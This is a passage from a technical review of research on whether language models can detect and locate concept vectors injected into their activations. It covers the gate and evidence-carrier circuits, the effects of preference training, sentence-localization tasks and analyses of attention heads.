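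Other results make the mixture less plausible. If contraction depended only on length, it should affect pairs of undetected concepts about as much as pairs of detected ones, unless the two groups' vectors differed greatly in length. Among the 500 concepts, longer vectors were detected slightly less often, with a rank correlation of −0.15. Contraction could still fit these results if some directions disrupt the later layers more than others do, but then something in those layers must treat the directions differently, and the circuit is supposed to explain that difference. Asking factual questions under the same injections would have tested the mixture more directly, but Macar and colleagues report no such control.

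They give one more argument for nonlinearity, based on how well different quantities predict a concept's detection rate. $R^2$ is the share of variation in these rates that a predictor accounts for, measured on concepts left out of the fitting. The classification score in the last column is the chance that the predictor ranks a random detected concept above a random undetected one.

| Predictor | R² | Classification score |
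|---|---|---|
| Position along d | 0.309 | 0.822 |
| Whole concept vector, linear formula | 0.444 | 0.857 |
| Features of later MLP layers | 0.624 | 0.898 |

The team takes the last row to mean that later layers compute something nonlinear from the vector. That is plausible, but features close to the output should predict the answer better under almost any mechanism. The linear formula was also fitted to 500 concepts in a space of 5,376 dimensions, which may be too few to find the best linear formula. The later features have a small advantage on the simpler task of telling detected from undetected concepts. The results with opposite vectors are better evidence that the computation is nonlinear.

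### Finding the components

To locate the computation, Macar and colleagues took each layer after the injection in turn and replaced its MLP's output on injected trials with that MLP's average output on normal trials. The replacement had the largest effect at layer 45, almost three quarters of the way through the model, where it cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45's MLP was also the only component whose output from an injected run noticeably raised detection when patched into a normal run. Replacing the output of whole attention layers made little difference.

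An MLP layer is hard to read neuron by neuron, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The team therefore used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate one MLP layer using a much larger set of components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. It approximates the layer's output as

$$m(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \text{constant}$$

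where $f_i(x)$ is the activity of feature $i$, which is never negative, and $v_i$ is the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream. Because so few features are active on any given text, a researcher can often label one by reading the passages that activate it most. Google DeepMind had published transcoders for Gemma 3 with about 262,000 features per layer, which is the main reason the team chose this model.

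To find features that favour "no", they scored each one by its direct effect on the yes–no logit difference:

$$\text{score}_i = f_i\;v_i\cdot(u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})$$

The researchers called the 200 features with the most negative scores gates. The top-ranked one, in layer 45, is most active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or a question answered with "No". A gate in layer 50 responds to phrases such as "look no further" and "to no avail". In the detection experiment, many gates were most active without an injection and became less active as the injection strength increased, whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector, so a plot of their activity against strength looks like an upside-down V.

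### What it means to ablate a gate

In most interpretability research, ablating a component means removing it or setting it to zero. If Macar and colleagues had done that to the gates, they would have removed a push towards "no" and should have seen more reports of injections. Their procedure did the opposite. They set each feature to the value it had on the same prompt *without* an injection, by adding

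$$\Delta = (T-F)\,v_i$$

to the MLP's output, where $F$ is the feature's current activity and $T$ the target. An injection turns the gates down, so ablating them in this sense turns them back up.

Doing this to the top gates on injected trials cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Conversely, giving the gates their values from injected trials when there was no injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of cases. Turning the gates down is therefore enough to cause false reports, though less often than a real injection causes true ones.

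Some of this follows from how the team chose the features. Turning up any feature that pushes towards "no" should lower detection, and the passages that activate the gates suggest that the gates belong to a general mechanism for negative answers. By the same reasoning, the 200 features that most favour "yes" should have a similar effect. But they had almost none, whether the experimenters restored their normal values on injected trials or copied their injected values into normal trials. So Gemma seems to answer "yes" because it loses its default "no" rather than because it gains a signal for "yes".

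Restoring the gates had much less effect on identification. When the experimenters wrote the claim of detection into the answer, leaving only the concept to fill in, Gemma named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time when the injection had turned the gates down and 46.2% when the gates were restored. Information about the concept must therefore reach the output largely by other routes. Identification also improved as the injection moved towards the last layers, while detection was best for injections in the middle layers.

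### Evidence carriers

A gate can't produce the upside-down V by itself. Its output has the form $\max(0,\,b-w\cdot\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the injected change, so along any line through activation space it either never rises or never falls. To decline on both sides of zero, the gate needs input from earlier features that respond to each side separately.

Macar and colleagues therefore searched the layers between the injection and the gates for features that become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output vectors suppress the gates. They call these features evidence carriers. Most are in the layers just after the injection, particularly layer 38. Some are obviously related to the injected concept. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to the vector for granite, and one for astronomical phenomena responds to the vector for constellations. Others,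 including features for interjections and informal changes of subject, respond to many different concepts.

The team then ablated carriers, again by restoring their normal values, and measured the top gate's activity. With six example concepts at strength 4, ablating all the carriers raised it from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Ablating only the top 5% also had a substantial effect, while ablating features with little estimated influence on the gate made almost no difference. The carriers therefore suppress the gate. The pattern held both for trees, which Gemma nearly always detected, and for monuments, which it never detected, although the gate stayed more active for concepts that Gemma rarely detected. Macar and colleagues suggest that Gemma misses these concepts because the carriers don't suppress the gate enough.

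As a check on this picture, the team estimated how much each feature contributes to the effect of the injection. The chain rule of calculus splits the effect of strength $s$ on the output $L$ into a sum over the features of a layer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial s} + \text{error}$$

A feature scores highly only if it responds to the injection and affects the answer. The error term covers whatever the features fail to reproduce. Because both derivatives change as the injection gets stronger, the team summed the contributions from zero to the final strength. Layer 45 again stood out among the MLPs, and when bread was injected, the top gate was one of the most important features in the network.

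### A toy gate

A small made-up example, which is an illustration and not a model of Gemma's actual weights, shows how carriers and a gate can detect opposite vectors. Let $\delta$ be the change that an injection makes to the activation. Each carrier computes $\max(0,\,w_i\cdot\delta)$, and the gate subtracts the total from a constant $b$:

$$g = \max\Bigl(0,\; b-\sum_i \max(0,\,w_i\cdot\delta)\Bigr)$$

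Injecting the bread vector from the earlier toy model, $(3,-1,0)$, at strength $\alpha$ gives $\delta=(3\alpha,-\alpha,0)$. Four carriers each respond to an increase or a decrease in one of the first two coordinates. For positive $\alpha$, one carrier gives $3\alpha$, another gives $\alpha$ and the other two give nothing. For negative $\alpha$, those other two give $3|\alpha|$ and $|\alpha|$, and the first two give nothing. The total is $4|\alpha|$ for either sign. The results below use $b=10$ and a yes–no logit difference of $4-g$.

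| Strength α | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from carriers | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Gate g | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Yes–no logit difference | 4 | 2 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of "yes" | 98% | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 98% |

The gate's row shows the upside-down V. At strength 2, ablating the gate in Macar and colleagues' sense means changing $g$ from 2 back to 10, which lowers the probability of "yes" from 88% to 0.2%. Setting the carriers back to zero has the same effect.

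No carrier responds to the third coordinate, so even a large injection of $(0,0,5)$ leaves the gate at 10 and is not detected. Such a circuit could therefore miss silk while detecting garlic every time. For the same reason, random noise might have little effect on a model that responds readily to concepts.

The example also suggests how a model could handle a baseline that changes from prompt to prompt, a difficulty Lindsey raised. Features for geology or food are normally inactive in a conversation about an experiment on language models, so almost any activity in them is out of place, and the circuit doesn't need a stored copy of the normal activation to detect it. But a conversation about geology would activate some of the same features, and the circuit would need some way to discount them. The work on Gemma doesn't show whether or how it does this.

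### How training produces the circuit

Gemma's base version, like the base models that Lindsey tested, could not tell injected trials from control trials. It claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injected ones. To find out which stage of later training enables a model to tell them apart, Macar and colleagues studied OLMo 3.1 32B, because its developers have published a copy of the model after each stage.

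After pretraining, OLMo's developers first applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. OLMo still gave many false positives at this point. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta m}\bigr), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

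where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that it gave before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to $m$. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. After DPO, OLMo's false positives dropped to about zero while it still reported some of the injections.

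To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the team trained the supervised fine-tuned copy of OLMo further with LoRA in several ways, using 5,000 preference pairs.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference probabilities | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected assigned at random | +0.6 |
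| DPO with preferred and rejected reversed | −21.8 |

The model had to learn to favour good answers over worse ones, as seeing good answers alone was not enough. The subject of the answer pairs mattered less. The team trained separately on eight kinds of data, including code, mathematics and science, and each gave a positive difference, though for safety data it was not much larger than its margin of error. None of the eight had been chosen to teach a model about its own activations.

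Macar and colleagues did not work out why this happens. Preference training may mainly give the model a dependable "no". Without it, a model claims injections so often that a real one can barely raise the rate of such claims, and the gates supply this default. The model must also abandon the "no" when a vector is injected, but the carriers could be ordinary features left over from pretraining. Preference training doesn't fully explain Gemma's behavior. When the team applied DPO to Gemma's base version, the difference between the two rates reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the version Google released.

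Evidence from inside Gemma fits this account. The upside-down V is much weaker in the base version. The comparison is a little uneven because the team used transcoders trained on the released version for both, and these may describe the base version less accurately. But the experiment that replaced one MLP's output at a time did not use transcoders, and in it no layer of the base version had the role that layer 45 has in the released version.

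Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability it creates. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from zero to 7.3%. When the team trained Gemma and four other models on preference pairs that favoured acknowledging something like inner states over denying them, detection rose in all five with few false positives. Training on pairs that favoured an emotional tone mostly produced false reports, so the gains did not come simply from more expressive language. Chat models often learn to deny having thoughts, which could easily suppress a true report of an injected thought.

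*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a related effect in a Claude model. After post-training, the word-linked directions began to show signs that the model was monitoring its own output. For instance, the direction for "BUT" became active when researchers wrote a reply for the model that went against its preferences. Whether this is related to Gemma's gates is unknown, but in both cases training a model to play an assistant changed how it responds to things that don't fit.

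### A trained vector that raises detection

Macar and colleagues also tried to improve detection by adding the same trained vector to the output of one MLP layer on every trial. They trained the vector on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts. The target answer was that the model detected a thought about the named concept on injected trials and detected nothing on control trials. For 100 new concepts, the best vector, at layer 29, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points. It raised the share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept correctly by 54.7 points. False positives stayed at zero.

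The toy gate shows how a constant could improve discrimination even though it is the same on injected and normal trials. Lowering $b$ from 10 to 8 raises the probability of "yes" at strength 1 from 12% to 50%, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% without an injection. The large gain without false positives is compatible with a plain shift towards "yes" on top of an existing detector. The logit lens supports this reading, since it shows a "YES" component in the vector's effect on the middle layers. A lower threshold does not explain why Gemma also became better at naming the concept when the claim of detection was already written for it. The training answers contained the names, so the vector may have taught the model to state them more directly.

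The team concludes that the vector amplifies existing mechanisms, because the best layers for injection stayed much the same. But their analysis also found that, with the vector in place, the top gate was already suppressed and the features that mattered most for the answer lay in the last few layers, so the vector may partly bypass the gates.

The vector did not improve Gemma's self-knowledge in general. In one test, the researchers checked how often the model's reasoning mentioned that a hint had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question. With the vector, this rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on MMLU questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on a harder set of science questions. Gemma also became worse at recognising replies that someone else had written for it, identifying 16.1% of them instead of 36.3%. Its answers were about half as long in these tests, so the researchers attribute the declines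 to the short, confident sentences used in training.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows that the effect of such an addition can depend heavily on the prompt. The study asked a model that takes both images and text to distinguish what it had seen from a concept injected into its activations. Under one prompt, the model reported no injections until the researchers added a certain direction. It then reported them in 80% of trials and gave a correct, clean report in 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under the study's standard prompt, the same direction caused an 83% false-alarm rate, with invented thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, it raised "yes" answers to 39% but correct reports only to 2.7%, and the model often said that it had *seen* the injected concept. Under the first prompt, a correct report seems to have been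 available but blocked. Under the other two, the direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" but did little to make its answers correct. Macar's vector works well on the question it was trained for, but might not work as well on others.

### How well the evidence supports the circuit

The account of carriers and gates depends on transcoders, which only approximate the model's layers. The interventions acted on the model itself, so the changes in detection are real, but a different set of transcoders might divide the same computation into different features. Zou and colleagues make this criticism, and also object to choosing features by a score cut-off and to using a language model to grade free-form answers. The evidence for layer 45 is less vulnerable to the first two criticisms because it required no transcoder.

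The evidence for the gates is stronger than the evidence for the carriers. Restoring fewer than 200 gates removed about three quarters of Gemma's detections. Getting a slightly smaller effect from carriers required restoring 441,000 of them, around 7% of all the features in the layers examined. Copying the injected values of all these carriers into normal trials made Gemma report an injection only about 10.5% of the time, less than half the rate for the gates. With so many weak contributors, it is hard to say that the carriers form a distinct part of the model with its own function, and they may just be the features that an injected vector happens to activate.

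Suppression of the top gate also poorly predicts which concepts Gemma will detect. The correlation between the gate's activity and detection was −0.228, so this gate alone accounts for about 5% of the variation. Other gates must contribute, and perhaps attention does too. No single attention head had much effect in Gemma's yes-or-no task, but Macar and colleagues found that attention layers help carry the signal, though they did not determine the layers' exact role. In a task about where an injection took place, Zou and colleagues found small groups of attention heads that affect whether a model reports an injection.

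Even if this account is roughly right, the circuit it describes is simple. In the toy version, the carriers' total is the sum of the absolute changes in two coordinates. This measures how far the activation has moved, much like the distance in the irregularity view, but ignores some directions. The circuit is therefore better seen as a way to build an irregularity detector than as an alternative to one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* claims only a "limited but mechanistically grounded ability" to recognise some changes. Nothing in the circuit as described distinguishes a geology feature activated by an injected vector from the same feature activated by a text about rocks. Gemma 3 27B was among the models that failed when Singh and colleagues asked them to tell an injection from a manipulative prompt.

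## Whether models can say where the injection was made

Much of the evidence that models detect injections comes from questions where "yes" is the correct answer, so an injection that makes a model more likely to say "yes" can look like detection. Asking where the injection was made avoids this problem, because a bias towards "yes" favours no location over another, and a general loss of confidence only moves the model's answers closer to chance.

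### Godet's five sentences

Victor Godet, who had earlier found that injection moved Mistral towards "yes" on both the detection question and a false sum, published a task of this kind in *Introspection via localization* (December 2025). Godet explained injected thoughts to the model, listed five short sentences such as "The dog barks loudly", and asked where the injected thought was. Godet also wrote the beginning of the answer, including the claim to have detected an injected thought, so the model only had to supply the sentence number.

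Each trial injected the same concept vector into each of the five sentences in turn, covering every token of the sentence. A model that always answers "3" therefore scores exactly 20%, even if it does so because a particular vector pushes it towards "3".

Accuracy at locating the injection rose above chance at about one billion parameters and improved with model size. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% when the injection was at its 18th layer, but this was the best result in a sweep with only 50 predictions per layer. When readers repeated the task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma 3 27B both scored about 90%. Godet wrote that there is "no way to fake high accuracy on this task" and concluded that even very small models can introspect.

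### Abstract sentences and typing errors

One of the readers of the post who tested that conclusion kept the injections but changed the question. The Qwen model named the injected sentence 89.2% of the time when asked about an injected thought, 90.0% when asked which sentence was most abstract, and 80.4% when asked which stood out. It named the injected sentence 4.6% of the time when asked which it preferred, and 1.0% when asked which was most concrete.

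Accuracy in the last two results was far below chance, so the model was using the altered activations to avoid the injected sentence. This rules out the idea that an injection marks a sentence as the answer to any question. Godet's own version of the preference question gave chance accuracy, which is also evidence against that idea.

But the result for "most abstract" suggests that a model could succeed without introspection. Godet's vectors ran from specific words to general ones, for example from "dog" to "animal", so they may have made a sentence about a dog seem more abstract to the model. This would be a first-order computation, in which the model uses the altered activation to judge the sentence without representing the activation as altered. When asked where a thought was injected, the model could then guess the sentence that seemed oddly abstract. Godet replied that a model that perceives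 an injection would naturally find the sentence more abstract, or notice that it stands out, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

Another reader visibly changed one sentence without injecting anything. Qwen and Gemma then chose the changed sentence every time when it had typing errors, and 87% of the time when it was in French. This is reasonable because the answer already included a claim of detection and the model had to pick a sentence. A more informative test put a visible change in one sentence and a real injection in another. In half of the conditions, the prompt also included a warning that one sentence might be a decoy that looked unusual but contained no injected thought.

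| Visible change to the decoy | No warning: chose injected / decoy | Warning: chose injected / decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 6% / 94% | 7% / 93% |
| Gibberish | 7% / 89% | 21% / 64% |
| Capital letters | 28% / 71% | 25% / 73% |
| One word per line | 42% / 58% | 47% / 52% |
| Text removed | 47% / 47% | 59% / 35% |
| French | 60% / 37% | 54% / 39% |

The model chose the sentence with typing errors 93% of the time, although anyone who understood the warning could have ruled that sentence out by reading it. Either the model has no separate signal for changes to its activations, or it can't use that signal when something more conspicuous is present. Singh and colleagues found a similar confusion when they asked models to distinguish injections from manipulative prompts.

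The models' choice still depends on what the prompt asks. When the prompt asked for a sentence without mentioning injected thoughts, Qwen chose the injected one only 28% of the time and Gemma 12%. So the models treat oddness as evidence when asked about injections, but they don't favour the odd sentence by default.

### Ten sentences and two strengths

Hahami and colleagues ran a ten-sentence version of Godet's task on Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers to the detection question and to factual questions shifted by the same amount. Without the factual questions, the model would have looked excellent at detection, because its answer to the detection question moved towards "yes" on 97.3% of trials with injections at layer 0 and strength 5.

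Llama 8B found the injected sentence at most 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It reached 88% with injections at layer 2 and strength 5, and fell to 76% at layer 3. The model therefore has information about the injection that it doesn't use when answering the yes-or-no question.

In a second task, Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths, so that a preference for either sentence would cancel out. Llama was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7 at layer 3, and 73% for strengths 2 and 6, where chance is 50%, so the information it uses evidently varies with the strength of the injection.

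Hahami and colleagues later compared six Llama and Gemma models and found that all except the one-billion-parameter Llama beat chance on both tasks, and that larger models generally did better. The exact scores are less certain. With five sentences, the three-billion-parameter Llama scored about 65% at the best settings and the eight-billion one 88%, but the paper's training tables give both models 100% before any training.

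When the injection was made at layer 11 or later, Llama 8B identified the injected sentence no more often than chance. To find out why, Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 and measured where attention from the last token increased most. In all 32 heads of layer 3, it always increased most towards the injected sentence out of the five. The logit lens showed the correct sentence number emerging much more slowly, with 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, as the trace of the injected vector in the residual stream shrank. Early injections, unlike late ones, leave enough layers to turn the signal into an answer before it fades. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model relies on general-purpose attention rather than a circuit specialised for introspection.

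Late injections may also have failed because their strengths were set as absolute lengths. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so the same vector makes a relatively smaller change later on. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by scaling each injection to the typical length of an activation at that layer, and depth still mattered. With vectors four times that length, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model found the right sentence out of nine 89.6% of the time for injections at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6 of 64.

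### Location before post-training

That OLMo model had received no training as an assistant. Rubin and colleagues compared its answers at different stages of its training with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the injection's location from the model's activation at the last token of the prompt. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1%.

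The probe reached 37.2% even before pretraining, when all the weights were random. A transformer with random weights still mixes a little of every earlier token into the last one, and apparently the mixture differs enough by position for a classifier to tell where a large disturbance came from. Pretraining therefore only has to teach the model to use information about position that the architecture already supplies. Rubin and colleagues conclude that finding the sentence does not have to mean that the model has any broader access to its own computation. They also note that the model may use different features from the ones the probe found.

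Yes-or-no detection develops differently from localization. Macar and colleagues found that OLMo 3.1 32B could tell injected trials from control trials only after preference training. Fornasiere and colleagues tested the same model using random noise and dropout. It could nearly always identify which of two copies of a sentence they had disturbed, but when they showed it one sentence, it rarely agreed that anything had happened. Preference training had made the model answer "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads, but had not made it less sensitive to the disturbance.

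Fornasiere and colleagues also found evidence against two simple explanations for success at finding the disturbed sentence. One is that the disturbance draws the model's answer to that sentence whatever the question. But at the strengths they used, models still answered over 95% of easy questions correctly, such as which of two sentences was about animals. The other is that the model assigns the disturbed sentence a lower probability. But when the disturbed copy came second, most models assigned it a higher probability than they would have without the disturbance.

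### Ten positions or "none"

All of these location tasks force the model to choose a place, but Zou and colleagues let it answer with either a label or "none". Their prompt lists ten labeled words, and they inject a concept vector into the activation at one of the words or at none. They read only the scores of the eleven possible answers at the first output token, so the model hasn't written anything from which it could infer an injection, and no second model has to grade the reply.

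They tested Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with digits, letters and number words as labels, in normal and shuffled order. Averaged over the six versions, the models named the right position on 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials respectively. On trials without an injection, they answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time. Llama's results depended heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, it reported a position on 87% of trials without an injection.

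These scores were obtained under favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which each model did best, which meant layer 0 or 3 and vectors three to six times as long as the original activation. They searched most of each model's English vocabulary and kept as concepts the 300 words whose vectors the model located most accurately. They then tested the models on new candidate words and a separate third of those 300 concepts, but not on an ordinary sample of concepts.

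For comparison, they injected random directions of the same length. In another control, they injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with the name of a concept. The table gives the share of trials in which each model named the right position when the labels were ordered digits.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-located concepts | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
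| Low-ranked concepts | 1.7% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Random directions | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Concept word in the text, no injection | 1.0% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

Injecting random directions didn't make the models report more positions than they did without an injection. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any sufficiently large change.

The comparison favors the concepts because they were strictly selected, while the random directions were not selected at all. Even the "low-ranked" concepts in the table came from the best 3,000 words of a first round. Qwen located these concepts hardly better than random directions, but Llama and Gemma located them clearly better, so the kind of direction does matter in those two models.

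Other experiments show that models can locate noise. When Rubin and colleagues made injections at layer 6, OLMo identified the right sentence on 32.6% of trials with random directions and 42.8% with concepts. Fornasiere and colleagues found that several models located plain noise without error. But they disturbed a whole sentence and, in the noise experiments, every layer, while Zou and colleagues altered one word at one layer. Zou and colleagues also offered "none" as an answer, which the other two teams did not. A weak trace of random noise could be enough to decide a forced choice but too weak to make a model choose a location over "none".

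The control with substituted words shows that the mere presence of the concept's name doesn't produce the effect. But one unrelated word in a list is much less odd than a sentence full of typing errors, so this control doesn't contradict the results with decoys.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues then trained a selection procedure to find the 32 attention heads in the middle layers whose outputs at the last token, when patched as a group, most changed whether the model reported a position. They call these *gate heads*. They searched separately for the heads that best switched reports on and those that best switched them off, and about half of the heads were in both groups. Each group makes up 3–4% of its model's heads.

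A few other heads determine which position the model reports. Zou and colleagues replaced each head's output in turn with its value from a run without an injection. Accuracy dropped most for two heads in Qwen, one in Llama and two in Gemma. These *router heads* lie slightly later than the gate heads. After an injection, they attend more strongly to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen named that word's position on 63% of trials and Llama on 70%. Gemma did so on only 36% and still named the true position on 28%.

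To separate the two roles, they patched two sets of outputs into a run with no injection. The gate outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router outputs came from a run with an injection at another. The lower half of the table gives the models' answers.

| Average over six label versions | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected run: answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
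| Injected run with normal gate outputs: answers "none" | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Normal run: reports a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Normal run with injected gate outputs: reports a position | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| **Gate and router outputs from different positions** | | | |
| Names the router's position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Names the gate's position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Names one of the other eight | 9% | 33% | 16% |
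| Answers "none" | 50% | 26% | 39% |

The models reported the router's position far more often than the gate's. The difference was clearest in Qwen, where about three quarters of the reported positions were the router's. In Llama, only about half were, and most of the rest were positions with no injection.

Router outputs alone usually didn't make the models report a position, even though information about the position was available to the later layers. When an injected run had normal gate outputs and router outputs copied from an injected run, the models still answered "none" on 54–76% of trials.

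The selection procedure optimised for these changes in reporting, so some effect on the training data was inevitable. But the gate heads also worked for new concepts, new words and five sets of labels that were not used to select them, which is evidence that they are a real part of the mechanism. They were also more effective than random groups of 32 heads from the same layers.

### How an injection changes what a head does

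A model could locate some concepts better than others because the injection alters a gate head's inputs more for those concepts, or because the head is better at reading those alterations. To compare these possibilities, Zou and colleagues split the change in the head's behaviour into separate terms.

Let $q$ be the head's query at the last token, $k_t$ the key at position $t$, and $d$ the dimension of the keys. The attention score is $s_t = k_t\cdot q/\sqrt d$. With superscript 0 for a normal run and $I$ for an injected one, the change in the score is

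$$\Delta s_t = \frac{k_t^I\cdot q^I - k_t^0\cdot q^0}{\sqrt d}$$

Subtracting $k_t^0\cdot q^I$ from the numerator and adding it back gives

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta k_t\cdot q^I}{\sqrt d} + \frac{k_t^0\cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt d}$$

This step is exact. The first term comes from the change in the key and uses the injected run's query. The second comes from the change in the query and uses the old key. The query can change because earlier heads have moved some of the disturbance to the last token.

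The same step works for the head's output. Let $c_t = W_O W_V h_t$ be what the head would copy from position $t$, and $a_t$ the attention weight it gives that position. The output is $o=\sum_t a_t c_t$, and it changes by

$$\Delta o = \sum_t a_t^I\,\Delta c_t + \sum_t \Delta a_t\, c_t^0$$

Here the first sum is new content that the head copies from the altered positions, and the second is old content with new weights. The two decompositions are linked, because the new weights depend on the changes in score. A change of $\Delta s_t$ multiplies the old weight of position $t$ by $\exp(\Delta s_t)$, and softmax then divides all the weights by a common number $Z$ so that they add up to one:

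$$a_t^I = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp(\Delta s_t)\,a_t^0$$

Removing one term at a time shows which ones matter for the report. For well-located concepts with digits as labels, Gemma's accuracy was 83.7%. It fell to 58.2% without the changed keys but only to 83.1% without the changed query. It fell to 13.9% without the new content and to 74.1% without the new weights. The order was the same in Qwen and Llama. The effects in Qwen were similarly large, but Llama's accuracy never fell below 54% when one term was missing, so these heads explain less of its performance.

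### Two changes of equal size

The changed keys at the ten positions form a table, with one row for each position. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a size $\sigma$, a single direction $w$ in the space of keys, and a profile $p$ that gives its share at each position. The directions are perpendicular to each other, and the largest pattern comes first. Multiplying the table by the query then gives

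$$\Delta K\,q^I = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(w_i\cdot q^I)\,p_i$$

So how much each pattern affects the scores depends on how large the pattern is, how closely its direction matches the query, and where it falls. A change perpendicular to the query doesn't affect the scores, however large.

For example, suppose a head has keys of four numbers and the query $(1,0,0,0)$, so that $\sqrt d=2$, and normally gives one position 5% of its attention. Two concepts each change the key at that position by a vector of length 5. Only one row of the table changes, so there is only one pattern. The direction of that pattern is the change vector divided by the vector's length.

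| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the key | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (1.4, 4.8, 0, 0) |
| Size σ | 5 | 5 |
| Direction w | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.28, 0.96, 0, 0) |
| Match with the query, w·q | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Change in score, σ(w·q)/2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Attention after the injection | 28% | 10% |

Concept A draws almost three times as much attention as concept B, so B's change would have to be nearly three times as long to have the same effect.

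Zou and colleagues measured these quantities in the gate heads for well-located and low-ranked concepts. For the head's output, they applied the same decomposition to the new content, and the matching quantity is how well the head's attention weights fit the positions where the content changed. The table gives the average for well-located concepts divided by the average for low-ranked ones.

| Ratio, well-located to low-ranked | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
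|---|---|---|---|
| Keys: size of the largest pattern | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Keys: match with the query | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Content: size of the five largest patterns | 1.12–1.22 | 1.04–1.08 | 1.09–1.18 |
| Content: match with the attention weights | 1.49–3.85 | 1.13–1.48 | 1.37–2.90 |

In every model, the two groups differ more in alignment than in size. The difference is modest in Llama.

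At the token after the altered word, the average change in attention score was 5.3 times as large for Qwen's well-located concepts, but the size and alignment of the largest pattern account for a factor of only about 2.3. The rest comes mainly from how consistently the change falls on the right position and raises its score.

The comparison is also only a correlation. Zou and colleagues didn't alter the match between key and query to see whether a poorly located concept would become easy to locate. They did test the content patterns directly. Removing the five largest patterns from each gate head cut accuracy from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama. Removing all the others lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points in each model.

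### Why attention matters more in this task

Macar and colleagues, by contrast, traced yes-or-no detection in Gemma 3 27B mainly to MLP layers and found no attention head or attention layer that mattered much. Why would attention heads be decisive for locating an injection but nearly irrelevant to detecting one?

The most important difference is where the injected vector is when the model answers. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues followed, the injection covers the question and continues through the answer. The vector is therefore present at the token from which the model produces "yes" or "no", and an MLP can respond to it there. Zou and colleagues alter one earlier word and leave the last token unchanged. An MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention can carry information about the change to the end of the prompt. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in OLMo.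 When they blocked all attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the disturbance at those tokens disappeared completely.

This guarantees that attention matters in the location task, but not that so few heads would control it. The methods also differ, since Zou and colleagues selected 32 heads together from several layers, whereas Macar and colleagues examined heads individually and attention layers one at a time. If several heads in different layers can do the same job, removing any one of them changes little. Gemma 27B might therefore have an important group of heads that Macar's tests would miss. Zou and colleagues did not examine what the MLPs contribute. Both studies describe "gates" with broadly the same function, but nobody has shown that one feeds into the other.

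### The output-shift view and the anomaly view

Models can find the altered position, so the output-shift view can't be a complete account of what they can do. This doesn't weaken the view as an account of yes-or-no answers, because Llama 8B's "yes" carries no information about the injection even at settings where the model usually picks the right sentence.

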